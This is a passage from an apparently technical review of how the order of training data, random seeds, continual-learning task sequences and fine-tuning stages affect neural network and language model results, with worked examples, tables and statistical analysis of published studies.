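In the earlier toy network with a learning rate of 0.01, two epochs in the order A B C D leave the weight at −0.0008. Reversing the second epoch to D C B A leaves it at 0.00002. At a learning rate of 0.5, the reversed epoch almost erases the effect of the first and leaves the weight at 0.53, so the effects of the two orders cancel only when the steps are small.

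Rajput and colleagues prove faster rates on strongly convex quadratic losses:

| Scheme | Without reversal | With reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Single shuffle | $1/(nK^2)$ | $1/(nK)^2 + 1/(nK^4)$ |
| Random reshuffling | $1/(nK)^2 + 1/(nK^3)$ | $1/(nK)^2 + 1/(nK^5)$ |

The theorem for a single shuffle requires about 44,000 epochs for 1,000 examples and a condition number of 10. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, FlipFlop performed about the same as ordinary reshuffling.

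Nguyen, Phan and Kalagnanam (2026), in *Learning to Shuffle*, searched for new ordering rules by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a shuffling program. The resulting rule compares the training loss with that of the previous epoch. If the loss has fallen enough, the rule shuffles blocks of neighbouring examples without changing the order inside each block. Otherwise it shuffles all examples individually. In some epochs it also reverses the order. Nguyen and colleagues report consistent gains over the standard schemes, but they tested the rule as a whole, so it is unclear from those gains which part helped.

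Their theory covers reversal and blocks separately. For reversal, they prove that if an epoch is run in both forward and reverse order from the same starting weights and the two results are averaged, the order of the examples affects the result only through terms of size $\eta^3$, instead of $\eta^2$. This averaging requires twice the computation, and the discovered rule does not use it.

Their argument for blocks compares the average gradient over $k$ blocks with the average over $k$ single examples, although the blocks contain many more examples. When both averages cover the same number of examples, block shuffling helps only if the block averages vary less than the averages of random groups, as they do when each block contains a balanced mixture. Blocks of similar examples don't help. For example, if a dataset of 1,000 examples is divided into blocks of ten and all the examples in a block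 have the same gradient, the squared running sum at the end of a block is about ten times as large as with ordinary shuffling.

### Use in large language models

GraB's three extra vectors would take up 84 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights at four bytes per number. Adam already keeps two vectors of 28 gigabytes each. GraB also balances raw gradients, but Adam rescales them before each step, so a small running sum of gradients does not ensure a small running sum of updates.

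In single-pass pretraining, the larger obstacle is that GraB has no earlier gradients for the documents it needs to order, because it computes a document's gradient only when the model trains on that document. Mohtashami and colleagues' alternative computes every gradient before the epoch starts, which doubles the number of gradient computations. In a long epoch, many of those gradients would also be out of date by the time the model reached the documents.

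These ordering methods are better suited to fine-tuning for several epochs, because each example is used again and the weights usually move less. Li and colleagues prove that a good fixed order keeps its advantage if the weights stay close enough to where they started. Lu and colleagues' tests on BERT-Tiny are evidence that ordering helps fine-tuning, but the model is too small to show whether large models would also benefit.

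GraB's guarantee for strongly convex losses also requires more epochs than the condition number, which few large training runs would have. Kim and colleagues prove that a good order exists even in shorter runs. If every example's loss is strongly convex, some single permutation, repeated in every epoch, gives an error of at most order

$$\frac{H^2L^2G_*^2}{\mu^3n^2K^2}$$

where $H$ grows roughly with $\sqrt d$ and $G_*$ limits the size of each example's gradient at the minimum. Ignoring constants, this beats independent draws when the total number of steps, $nK$, exceeds $H^2\kappa^2$. With $H^2=10$ and a condition number $\kappa$ of 1,000, that takes ten million steps, or 100 epochs over 100,000 examples. The theorem shows only that such a permutation exists and gives no practical way to find it.

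## How much final models differ between shuffles

Training on two random shuffles of the same data usually produces networks with almost the same accuracy, although their predictions differ on many individual examples. The differences are larger when fine-tuning is unstable or when the test data differs from the training data.

### Separating order from starting weights

To measure the effect of order alone, researchers fix the initialization seed and train many times with different data-order seeds. They then do the reverse, and finally vary both seeds together. Comparing the three spreads shows how the two sources combine. Write the score of a run with starting weights $i$ and data order $j$ as

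$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score, $a_i$ is the advantage of starting weights $i$ averaged over all orders, and $b_j$ is the advantage of order $j$ averaged over all starting weights. The remainder $c_{ij}$ belongs to the particular combination. It also absorbs any randomness outside the two seeds, such as hardware rounding. If the variances of these parts are $A$, $B$ and $C$, the experiments measure:

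| Seed that varies | Variance between runs |
|---|---|
| Data order only | $B + C$ |
| Initialization only | $A + C$ |
| Both | $A + B + C$ |

If a good order helped regardless of the starting weights, $C$ would be small, and the variance from changing both seeds would be the sum of the variances from changing each one alone. If any change sends training down a different path, $C$ dominates and all three experiments give about the same spread. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests a large $C$. Other studies found conflicting rankings of the sources. Jordan cites work that found a larger effect from order than from starting weights, and work that found no effect from fixing the order.

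### Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights, on four language tasks. All runs started from the same pretrained weights, apart from 2,048 random weights in a new final layer. For each task, they trained a model with every combination of initialization seed and data-order seed. Three small tasks had 25 seeds of each kind, or 625 runs per task. SST, a larger task of judging whether a film review is positive, had 15 of each, or 225 runs.

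| Task | Training examples | Spread with one seed fixed | Spread with both varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (spotting paraphrases) | 3,700 | 0.058–0.059 | 0.061 |
| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | 2,500 | 0.066–0.067 | 0.069 |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 8,600 | 0.090–0.095 | 0.101 |
| SST (film reviews) | 67,000 | 0.0024–0.0028 | 0.0028 |

The spreads are standard deviations of scores where 1 is perfect, so squaring them gives a rough estimate of the three variances. On the small tasks, the combination term $C$ accounts for about 70–85% of the total variance, so most of the variation between runs came from the pairing of an order with a set of starting weights.

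Much of the spread on these tasks came from runs that failed partway through training and ended with scores close to what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. The best RTE run reached 77.3%, while earlier publications using the same model reported about 70%.

Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds of each kind differed significantly on every task. But they chose those seeds after seeing the scores, and the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would typically give a p-value of about 0.008. For data order on the three small tasks, the p-values were between 0.003 and 0.011, so they are hardly evidence that any order was good in general. On SST the p-value was 0.000013, far below the roughly 0.02 expected from 15 equally good seeds, so some orders there probably did help with most starting weights. The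 evidence for good starting weights is stronger, since one initialization seed ranked in the top three on all four tasks.

### Ten thousand seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) searched for extreme results in image classification. One seed controlled all the randomness in each run, so the results include the effect of order but do not isolate it.

| Training | Runs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
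|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 89.01% | 90.83% |
| CIFAR-10, longer | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 90.14% | 91.41% |
| ImageNet, from a pretrained ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 75.25% | 75.69% |

The ImageNet runs come closest to isolating order, because they shared all their starting weights except those of the final layer.

Picard points out that reviewers at selective conferences would accept a gap of 1.8 points as a real advance. Ordinary variation between seeds produces a gap this large when someone tries enough of them, so it doesn't mean that any seed was exceptional. Ten thousand draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.23 span about 1.8 points on average, and 50 draws with a standard deviation of 0.10 span about 0.45. Picard worries more about the same effect across a whole research field, where researchers try many small changes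 and conferences favour the best scores. Published results can then overstate a method even if nobody searched for a lucky seed on purpose.

### Variation in pretraining

Separating the seeds is much more expensive in pretraining, and the experiments are smaller. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, did it for language models with 300 million weights and 200 million tokens (word pieces) of web text. The models trained for 16 epochs and repeated a single shuffle. There were five runs per condition:

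| Seed that varies | Standard deviation of the final loss |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.0082 |
| Initialization only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two seeds had independent, additive effects, varying both would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0076^2+0.0072^2}\approx 0.0105$. The measured value is lower, at 0.0082, and Kim, Kotha and colleagues take it as agreeing with Summers and Dinneen's finding that a little instability produces most of the variation. Five runs are too few to show this. If the losses follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from five runs extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, or about 0.005 to 0.024 here, which includes 0.0105. Nor can we tell from these data whether order or starting weights matter more.

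Either way, the spread is small, less than a tenth of the 0.09 difference between the lowest losses the researchers project for two of their training methods. But models with similar losses can still make different predictions. Averaging predictions helps only when the models make different errors, and averaging several models that differed only in data order gave most of the benefit of a full ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are averaged). This was slightly more than the benefit from averaging models that differed only in their starting weights.

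van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide more runs without separating the seeds. They trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia language models, with 14 to 410 million weights, which makes 50 runs together with the originals. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order. It also changed the training sequences themselves, because the code shuffled documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length.

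Accuracy was mostly consistent across the ten seeds of each model size. The exceptions were two runs with 410 million weights, which had loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy. The statistics of their weights became unusual long before their scores fell. These statistics have limited use as a warning, because reliable predictions of the final score needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

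The models' answers to individual questions differed more than their average accuracy did. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement with the original seed settled at about 0.5. If chance would produce 25% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

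Accuracy can vary more in larger models that are still weak at the tested skills. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that random starting weights, shuffling or both can change benchmark accuracy by 2–4% for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Researchers testing new designs at this scale are often looking for gains no larger than that. The figure does not separate the effect of order from that of starting weights, and it applies to individual benchmarks, so an average over many should vary less.

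### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

With a very small training set, the order can matter more than the choice of examples. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models to translate from English into Afrikaans, German or Filipino. For each model and language, they drew ten random sets of 100 sentence pairs and trained on ten shuffles of each set. They split the variance in translation quality into variance between shuffles of the same set and variance between the averages of different sets.

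The order of the examples accounted for 53–90% of the variance with 100 examples and 65–94% with 500. Because an average over only ten shuffles is noisy, the calculation would attribute about 9% of the variance to the choice of examples, and 91% to their order, even if the choice made no difference. The experiment therefore detected no effect from the choice of examples in the cases where order accounted for 90% or more. At 53%, order and choice mattered about equally.

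The shares do not measure the absolute size of the effect. They may also include other randomness, because the training seed that changed the shuffle can also control dropout. The experiments used a single learning rate and batches of eight, so an epoch of 100 examples had only 13 updates. Flores and colleagues expect that larger batches could weaken the effect.

The researchers looked for a property that good orders share, such as rising difficulty or sentence length, and found no strong evidence of one. In one shuffle for Filipino, with batches of one example, the model trained on the word *panalangin* ("prayer") at step 91 and then used it wrongly in 253 of 1,012 test sentences, even after several epochs. In another shuffle, the word came up at step 14 and the model did not develop this problem.

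### Lucky seeds and finite test sets

A network that scores above average on one test set might be a better network, or it might only have got more of that set's borderline examples right. To find out which, Jordan did 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. He split the 10,000 test images in half and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other.

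After short training, networks that did better on the first half also did better on the second, so some of these networks really were better. After 64 epochs, this relationship almost disappeared. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average.

This is what would happen if each network made its errors independently on different images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that get image $i$ wrong, independent errors on $n$ images give a variance of

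$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For 64 epochs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the measured one leaves an estimate of how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images:

| Training length | Spread on the test set | Estimated spread on unlimited similar images |
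|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 0.033 points |

These runs varied all the sources of randomness together, so data order alone should cause no more variation than all of them combined. For a standard, fully trained image classifier, picking the shuffle with the best test score therefore barely improves performance on new images.

### Deriving the variance from the error rate

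When there are only two classes, the error rate is enough to predict the spread. The derivation assumes only calibration, which means that among all the examples that a share $q$ of training runs assign to class 1, a share $q$ really belong to class 1. For instance, if 30% of runs label each picture in a group "cat", 30% of those pictures should show cats.

Consider one such example. If it belongs to class 1, a run gets it wrong with probability $1-q$, and if it belongs to class 2, with probability $q$. Calibration gives the chances of the two cases, so the expected error is

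$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Whichever class is correct, the outcome behaves like a biased coin flip with variance $q(1-q)$, which is half the expected error. Averaging $n$ independent flips divides the variance by $n$, so the test error has

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

With an error rate of 6% and 10,000 test examples, the variance is $0.06/20{,}000 = 0.000003$, and the standard deviation is 0.17 percentage points. Jordan proves an exact version that adds a term for real differences in quality between runs. He checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, one for each way of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. It predicted the spreads almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$).

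With more than two classes, the theory gives only a lower limit, which is the error rate divided by the product of $n$ and the number of classes. For ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10, this limit is about 0.07 points, half the measured spread.

### When the differences are real

This pattern doesn't hold when training is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, one of the tasks in Dodge and colleagues' study. For the smaller BERT-base, the test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but he estimates that only 0.21 would remain with unlimited test data. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 2.24 points, and he estimates that 2.08 would remain, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the models.

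This result helps settle a disagreement about whether to search for good seeds. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) recommends tuning the seed like the learning rate or any other setting. That makes sense for BERT-large, because a run that does well on validation data is probably a better model. For BERT-base, the top 15% of runs on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data, so most of the apparent gain came from fitting the seed to the validation set.

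Accuracy also varies more when the test data differs from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet photographs. The estimated real spread in accuracy was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on a collection of sketches. With the larger spread, 50 runs would typically include two whose accuracy on sketches in general differs by more than a point. Jordan does not know why accuracy varies more on sketches. Training on photographs may not determine how a network should treat sketches, so different runs may treat them differently.

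The choice of shuffle can change the answer on a single example even when overall accuracy is stable. By the derivation above, two runs disagree on an example with probability $2q(1-q)$. For calibrated networks this equals the expected error, so two networks with 6% error disagree on about 6% of examples. If such a network decided loan applications, about 6% of applicants could get a different decision from a retrained copy with the same accuracy.

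Accuracy on a small group of people also varies more than overall accuracy, because it is averaged over fewer examples. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 test examples come from a minority group, and the error rate is 6% for everyone. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.77 points for the minority and 0.18 for the majority, so the gap between the groups varies by about 0.8 points from run to run. An audit of one network could easily report an unfair gap that a second shuffle would reverse. A larger test set would reduce this noise, but runs can also differ in how they treat a group even when overall accuracy is stable, especially if the group is rare in the training data, and a larger test set would not remove those differences. In *PolyPythias*, measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to small, unreliable benchmarks than to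 real differences in bias.

Some abilities appear in one run but not in another, so an average score describes neither run. On MRPC and RTE, BERT-large's scores formed two clusters, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that did no better than guessing. Allen-Zhu argues that reasoning skills can also appear in some runs and not others. If the training data contains one-step and three-step problems but no two-step ones, a model may learn to solve the three-step problems only after very long training and at an unpredictable time. Whether a given run has the skill when training stops would depend heavily on chance.

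### How many runs a comparison needs

The spread between runs determines how many runs are necessary to tell two methods apart. Suppose that each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.2$ points, close to Picard's figure for CIFAR-10, and that one method is truly better by $\delta = 0.1$ points. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of runs per method is then approximately

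$$N = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 2 \times 2.8^2 \times \left(\frac{0.2}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 63$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power. Because the experimenter has to estimate the spread from the same runs, the exact answer is slightly higher, at 64. The number depends on the square of the gain:

| True gain | Runs per method |
|---|---|
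| 0.05 points | About 250 |
| 0.1 points | 64 |
| 0.2 points | 17 |

When the true gain is 0.1, the worse method appears better 36% of the time with one run per method. With five runs each, it still appears better 21% of the time, and the difference is statistically significant only about 11% of the time.

Using the same seeds for both methods would help only if a lucky seed for one were also lucky for the other. The large combination term in Dodge and colleagues' grid suggests that it often would not be. Enlarging the test set usually takes fewer resources than adding runs. If most of the spread is test-set noise, using four times as many test examples halves that noise and reduces the number of runs needed from 64 to about 17. A larger test set also makes the result more likely to hold for new data, which extra runs on the same examples cannot do.

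Published comparisons often fall far short of these numbers. Bethard examined 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half, such as relying on a single fixed seed. The expense of pretraining makes repeated runs difficult. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences improves language models with 500 million to 7 billion weights. They trained each configuration once, except for one comparison at 3 billion weights, which they repeated with three seeds. Their error bars show how much the gain varied between checkpoints of the same run, which can be much less than the variation between runs.

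Testing many configurations partly makes up for the missing repeats. The warm-up raised the average score by at least 0.6 points in nine of 12 combinations of model size and training data, and such a consistent advantage would rarely arise by chance. The evidence for any single combination is much weaker. At 1 billion weights, the warm-up lowered the score by 0.5 points on one data mixture, and another seed might have reversed that result.

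## The order of tasks in sequential training

Shuffling mixes all the data, so two shuffles differ only by chance. In continual learning, a network instead trains on one task after another, as when a language model is fine-tuned in stages. Later tasks can undo what the network learned from earlier ones, and how much they undo depends on the order of the tasks.

### Training as projection

Most of the theory uses a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Each task is then a set of equations that the weights should satisfy. The gradient of the squared error on a task is a combination of that task's inputs, so training moves the weights only in those directions. If training continues until the error is zero, it projects the weights onto the task's set of solutions, meaning that they end at the solution nearest to where they started.

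Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, assume that some weights $w_*$ solve every task at once. Training on the task at position $t$ then gives

$$w_t - w_* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w_*)$$

where the matrix $P_t$ removes the part of the remaining error that this task's examples can detect and leaves the rest. Unlike the gradual fading behind the recency effect, a projection erases the error completely in some directions and does not touch it in others.

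For example, suppose two weights start at (0, 0) and are trained on three tasks. Task A requires $w_1 = 1$, task C requires $w_2 = 1$, and task B requires $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2 = \sqrt2$, so the weights must add up to 2. The point (1, 1) solves all three.

| Order | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | Squared error on A | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C B | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
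| A B C | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

A and C involve different weights, so training on C does not affect A, but B involves both weights. Training on B straight after A raises $w_1$ to 1.5, which creates an error on A, and training on C then creates an error on B. When A and C are next to each other in the order, the weights reach (1, 1) from any starting point, and training on B then changes nothing. Only the two orders with B in the middle can leave an error.

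### Error as a function of task similarity

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derive the average final error for many random tasks of this kind. In their model, a few hidden factors generate each task's inputs and correct outputs. The matrix $C^{in}$ contains the similarity of the inputs for every pair of tasks, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same inputs. $C^{out}$ does the same for the outputs. After training on every task once, the total error is

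$$\epsilon = \left\|(C^{out})^{1/2}\left(I-(I+U)^{-1}C^{in}\right)\right\|_F^2$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, and $U$ keeps only the entries of $C^{in}$ above the diagonal. Reordering the tasks changes which entries are above the diagonal, so the error depends on the order. The formula holds only when there are far more inputs than hidden factors and not too many tasks.

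It becomes easier to read if all the tasks turn the hidden factors into outputs in the same way. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the input similarity of the tasks at positions $i$ and $j$, and let $r_j$ be the share of task $j$ that the model still has to learn when it gets there. Then

$$r_j = 1-\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}\,r_i, \qquad \epsilon=\sum_i\Big(\sum_{j>i}\rho_{ij}\,r_j\Big)^2$$

A later task damages an earlier one in proportion to their similarity and to how much the later task still has to change. Suppose that B has a similarity of 0.5 to both A and C, while A and C have a similarity of 0.25 to each other:

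| Order | Share left to learn at each task | Total final error |
|---|---|---|
| A C B | 1, 0.75, 0.125 | 0.066 |
| A B C | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.203 |
| B A C | 1, 0.5, 0.375 | 0.200 |

In the best order, the model has already learned most of B from A and C before it trains on B, so training on B does little damage. The order B A C has the same similarities between neighbouring tasks as A C B, in reverse, but three times the error, so the error depends on more than those similarities.

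### Two ordering rules

To find general rules, Li and Hiratani gave all pairs of tasks the same similarity and then calculated the effect of small deviations from it. With seven tasks and an average similarity of 0.3, making the first two tasks more alike raises the final error, whereas making the first and last more alike lowers it. The total similarity is the same in every order, so a good order puts the similar pairs where they do the least harm. This gives two rules:

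- **Periphery to core.** Start with the least typical task and end with the most typical one, which has the highest total similarity to the others.
- **Longest path.** Make neighbouring tasks as dissimilar as possible. If the distance between two tasks is their dissimilarity, this means visiting every task once by the longest route.

These are rules of thumb, because each is derived from only one part of the error. In simulations of the linear model, ordering tasks from periphery to core was reliably better than a random order only when the tasks were fairly similar on average.

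Li and Hiratani also applied the formula to five tasks in a chain, A to E, where tasks farther apart were less similar. The order A B C D E was among the worst at every strength of similarity. Good orders included A E C D B, which starts with the two ends. The worst order had about seven times the error of the best. In another example, with tasks arranged in a tree, the order that finished best was worse than average until about the fourth task, so someone choosing an order by early results would have rejected it.

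### Estimating similarity and testing the rules

For real tasks, Li and Hiratani estimate similarity by training a separate network on each task and testing it on the others without further training:

$$\rho_{AB}=1-\frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_B[W_A]}{\epsilon_B^{\text{shuffled}}[W_A]}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_A[W_B]}{\epsilon_A^{\text{shuffled}}[W_B]}}\right)$$

The first ratio is a network's error on task B after training on task A, divided by its error when B's labels are shuffled, which represents chance performance. The formula uses a square root because this error equals $(1-\rho)^2$ in the linear model. Five tasks require five training runs, compared with 120 for trying every order.

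Li and Hiratani tested the rules on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each dataset, they made 100 sets of five tasks, with each task being to tell two classes apart. Networks with two or three hidden layers trained on each task for five epochs. They compared the average final accuracy on all five tasks under each rule with the average over 30 random orders of the same set.

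Both rules beat random ordering and their own opposites on all three datasets. The periphery-to-core rule did slightly better than the longest-path rule, and its lead over its opposite grew as the number of CIFAR-100 tasks rose from three to seven. Similarity was measured on test images, which could have biased the result, but using training images instead made almost no difference.

The method needs data from every task before training starts. Anyone who has all the data could also mix the tasks together, which avoids the problem of order. Li and Hiratani reply that joint training can be impractical, for example when a robot needs time and effort to switch between tasks.

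### Greedy orders

Tsipory and colleagues studied rules for choosing the next task during training. By Pythagoras' theorem, each projection reduces the squared distance to the joint solution $w_*$ by the squared length of the step, so longer steps bring the weights closer to it. Under the maximum-distance rule, the next task is the unused one whose solutions are farthest from the current weights. Under the maximum-residual rule, it is the unused task with the highest loss, which is easier to calculate than the distance.

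In the two-weight example, after training on A, the weights are 1 away from C's solutions and 0.71 away from B's. Under the maximum-distance rule, C therefore comes next, and training on it moves the weights to (1, 1).

Both rules beat random orders on 50 artificial regression tasks with 100 weights and on 50 two-class tasks from CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 tasks, the researchers trained only a linear classifier on the features of an existing network and added a penalty for moving far from the previous weights. The maximum-residual rule worked equally well when it estimated the losses from 1% of the data.

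The theory supports greedy orders only in a special case, where each of $T$ tasks fixes the weights in all directions but one. The average loss under the maximum-distance rule is then at most $1/(eT)$, or about 0.007 for 50 tasks, on a scale where the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound for random orders shrinks equally fast as $T$ grows, so the theorem does not prove that greedy selection is better even in this case.

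Greedy selection can fail badly on other tasks. Tsipory and colleagues constructed $d-1$ tasks for a model with $d$ weights on which both greedy rules end with a loss of at least $1/8 - 1/(4d)$, however large $d$ is. In their simulation with 999 tasks, the loss slowly rose during training. Random orders avoid this failure because their expected loss after $k$ tasks is at most $13/\sqrt{k}$. This bound is loose. It is 0.41 at 999 tasks and falls below the greedy rules' minimum loss of about 0.125 only after roughly 10,800 tasks.

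The failure depends on using each task only once. If the maximum-distance rule may return to earlier tasks, its loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$. Repetition helps in the two-weight example, where training on A again after the bad order A B C moves the weights from (1.5, 1) to (1, 1). It did not always help in the classification tests. Tsipory and colleagues also suggest starting with greedy selection and switching to a random order once the steps become short. This hybrid keeps the guarantee for random orders, and in their experiment its results fell between those of greedy and random ordering.

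### Should neighbouring tasks be similar?

Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, found that networks forgot less when consecutive tasks were dissimilar, the opposite of what they had expected. They first used artificial tasks of classifying striped patterns, where they knew the true distance between tasks. Average forgetting was 5.6 percentage points lower in the order with the largest total distance between consecutive tasks than in the order with the smallest.

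For tasks whose true distance is unknown, they measured the curvature of the old task's loss in the direction of the new task's gradient. The path with the highest total curvature again led to less forgetting:

| Network and data | Reduction compared with the lowest-curvature path | Compared with a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, striped patterns | 6.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Two-layer network, MNIST | 9.8 | 5.3 |
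| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

All four differences in the middle column are statistically significant, but only the MNIST difference is significant in the last column. The experiments are therefore better evidence against the lowest-curvature path than for the highest-curvature path. Curvature is also an imperfect measure of dissimilarity because Bell and Lawrence did not adjust for the length of the gradient. A high value can mean only that the old network does badly on the new task.

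*Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) reports the opposite result for networks that train on each task's data only once. The networks trained on six tasks, two of them similar, and one of the similar pair always came first. In the version with the most similar pair, the two tasks had different images but the same classes (CIFAR-100) or the same rearrangement of pixels (MNIST). Moving the second similar task from position 2 to position 6 lowered average final accuracy from 23.6% to 21.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 75.4% to 73.6% on MNIST.

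The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues used 2,000 images per task in batches of 128, which gave their networks only 16 updates per task. In five of the six settings they report for this test, accuracy on earlier tasks rose on average during later training, so there was little net forgetting to prevent. Bell and Lawrence trained for at least 1,000 epochs per task. A network that has barely learned a task may gain most from further training on similar material, while a fully trained one mainly needs protection from later changes.

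The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the distance between the similar tasks, because moving the second one to the end changes both that distance and which task comes last.

Cao and colleagues' theory has the same limitation. They measure forgetting by how much farther the weights end up from each earlier task's best solution, and derive an upper bound on it for convex losses. The bound adds up the squared distances between the tasks' best solutions, with a weight for each pair of positions. A similar pair has a small distance, so it should go where the weight is largest. For strongly convex losses, the weights depend on

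$$q = 4(1-\eta\mu)^n$$

where $\mu$ is again the lowest curvature and $n$ is the number of examples per task. With $\eta\mu = 0.001$, $q$ falls below 1 at about 1,386 examples. For six tasks, and leaving out a common factor, the formula gives these weights:

| Positions of the similar pair | Weight if $q=0.5$ | Weight if $q=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.06 | 46 |
| 1 and 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 |

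Cao and colleagues conclude that similar tasks should be far apart when $q<1$ and close together when $q>1$. That follows only if one of the two tasks stays first. If both can move, positions 5 and 6 are exactly as good as 1 and 6 in both cases, so position in the sequence matters here, not closeness. The factor of 4 comes from inequalities used in the proof, and Cao and colleagues accept that the preference for $q>1$ reflects their bound rather than a property of SGD.

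### Performance during training and at the end

Placing similar tasks next to each other can also be better when performance during the sequence matters. Tsipory and colleagues distinguish the final loss on all tasks from regret, the average loss on each new task just before training on it. In the two-weight example, the losses before training are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in the order A B C, and 1, 1 and 0 in the order A C B. A B C has the lower total, 1.75 compared with 2, even though it ends with errors. Each of these losses in this example equals the squared length of the next step, so a lower total during training means a greater distance from the joint solution at the end.

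This explains some of the other results that favour placing similar tasks next to each other. Tsipory and colleagues point to studies that trained a separate model for each task. In that setup, nothing can be forgotten, and a similar previous task gives the next one a better start. *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning* (2025) also chooses the order by how well earlier tasks prepare the model for later ones, and reports that its measures of transfer correlate well with average accuracy.

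If a single model learns each task thoroughly and must still perform them all at the end, the evidence favours putting dissimilar tasks next to each other and the most typical task last. This evidence comes mainly from linear models and small image classifiers. For brief training on each task, Cao and colleagues' result needs a test that varies how far apart similar tasks are in the sequence while keeping the last task the same.

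## The order of fine-tuning stages in language models

Most of the experiments on task order used one training method throughout. The fine-tuning stages of a language model can differ in method as well as data, and several of these methods train the model on text it generated.

### What each stage learns from

| Stage | Source of the responses | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Fixed examples written by people or another model | Predict each token of the example |
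| Preference training | Pairs of responses to the same prompt, often the model's own | Make the preferred response more likely than the other |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | The model's own attempts | A program checks the final answer and gives 1 or 0 |
| On-policy distillation | The model's own attempts | A teacher model scores every token |

In RLVR, the code usually samples a group of answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's score by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a model that solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight contain both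 right and wrong answers. If SFT first raises the success rate to 25%, about 90% of groups contain both.

On-policy distillation similarly depends on the outputs of the model being trained, called the student. For each token the student generated, the training signal is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. The token becomes more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative, but the signal doesn't specify which token the student should have generated instead.

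The order of fine-tuning stages affects the resulting model for two reasons. As with two batches, the first update changes the gradients of the second. The first stage also changes which responses the second one trains on. As a result, a later stage can overwrite a skill the model learned earlier, and an early stage can limit what the model can learn afterward.

### Supervised fine-tuning before and after reinforcement learning

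Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, in both orders. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| SFT only | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 |
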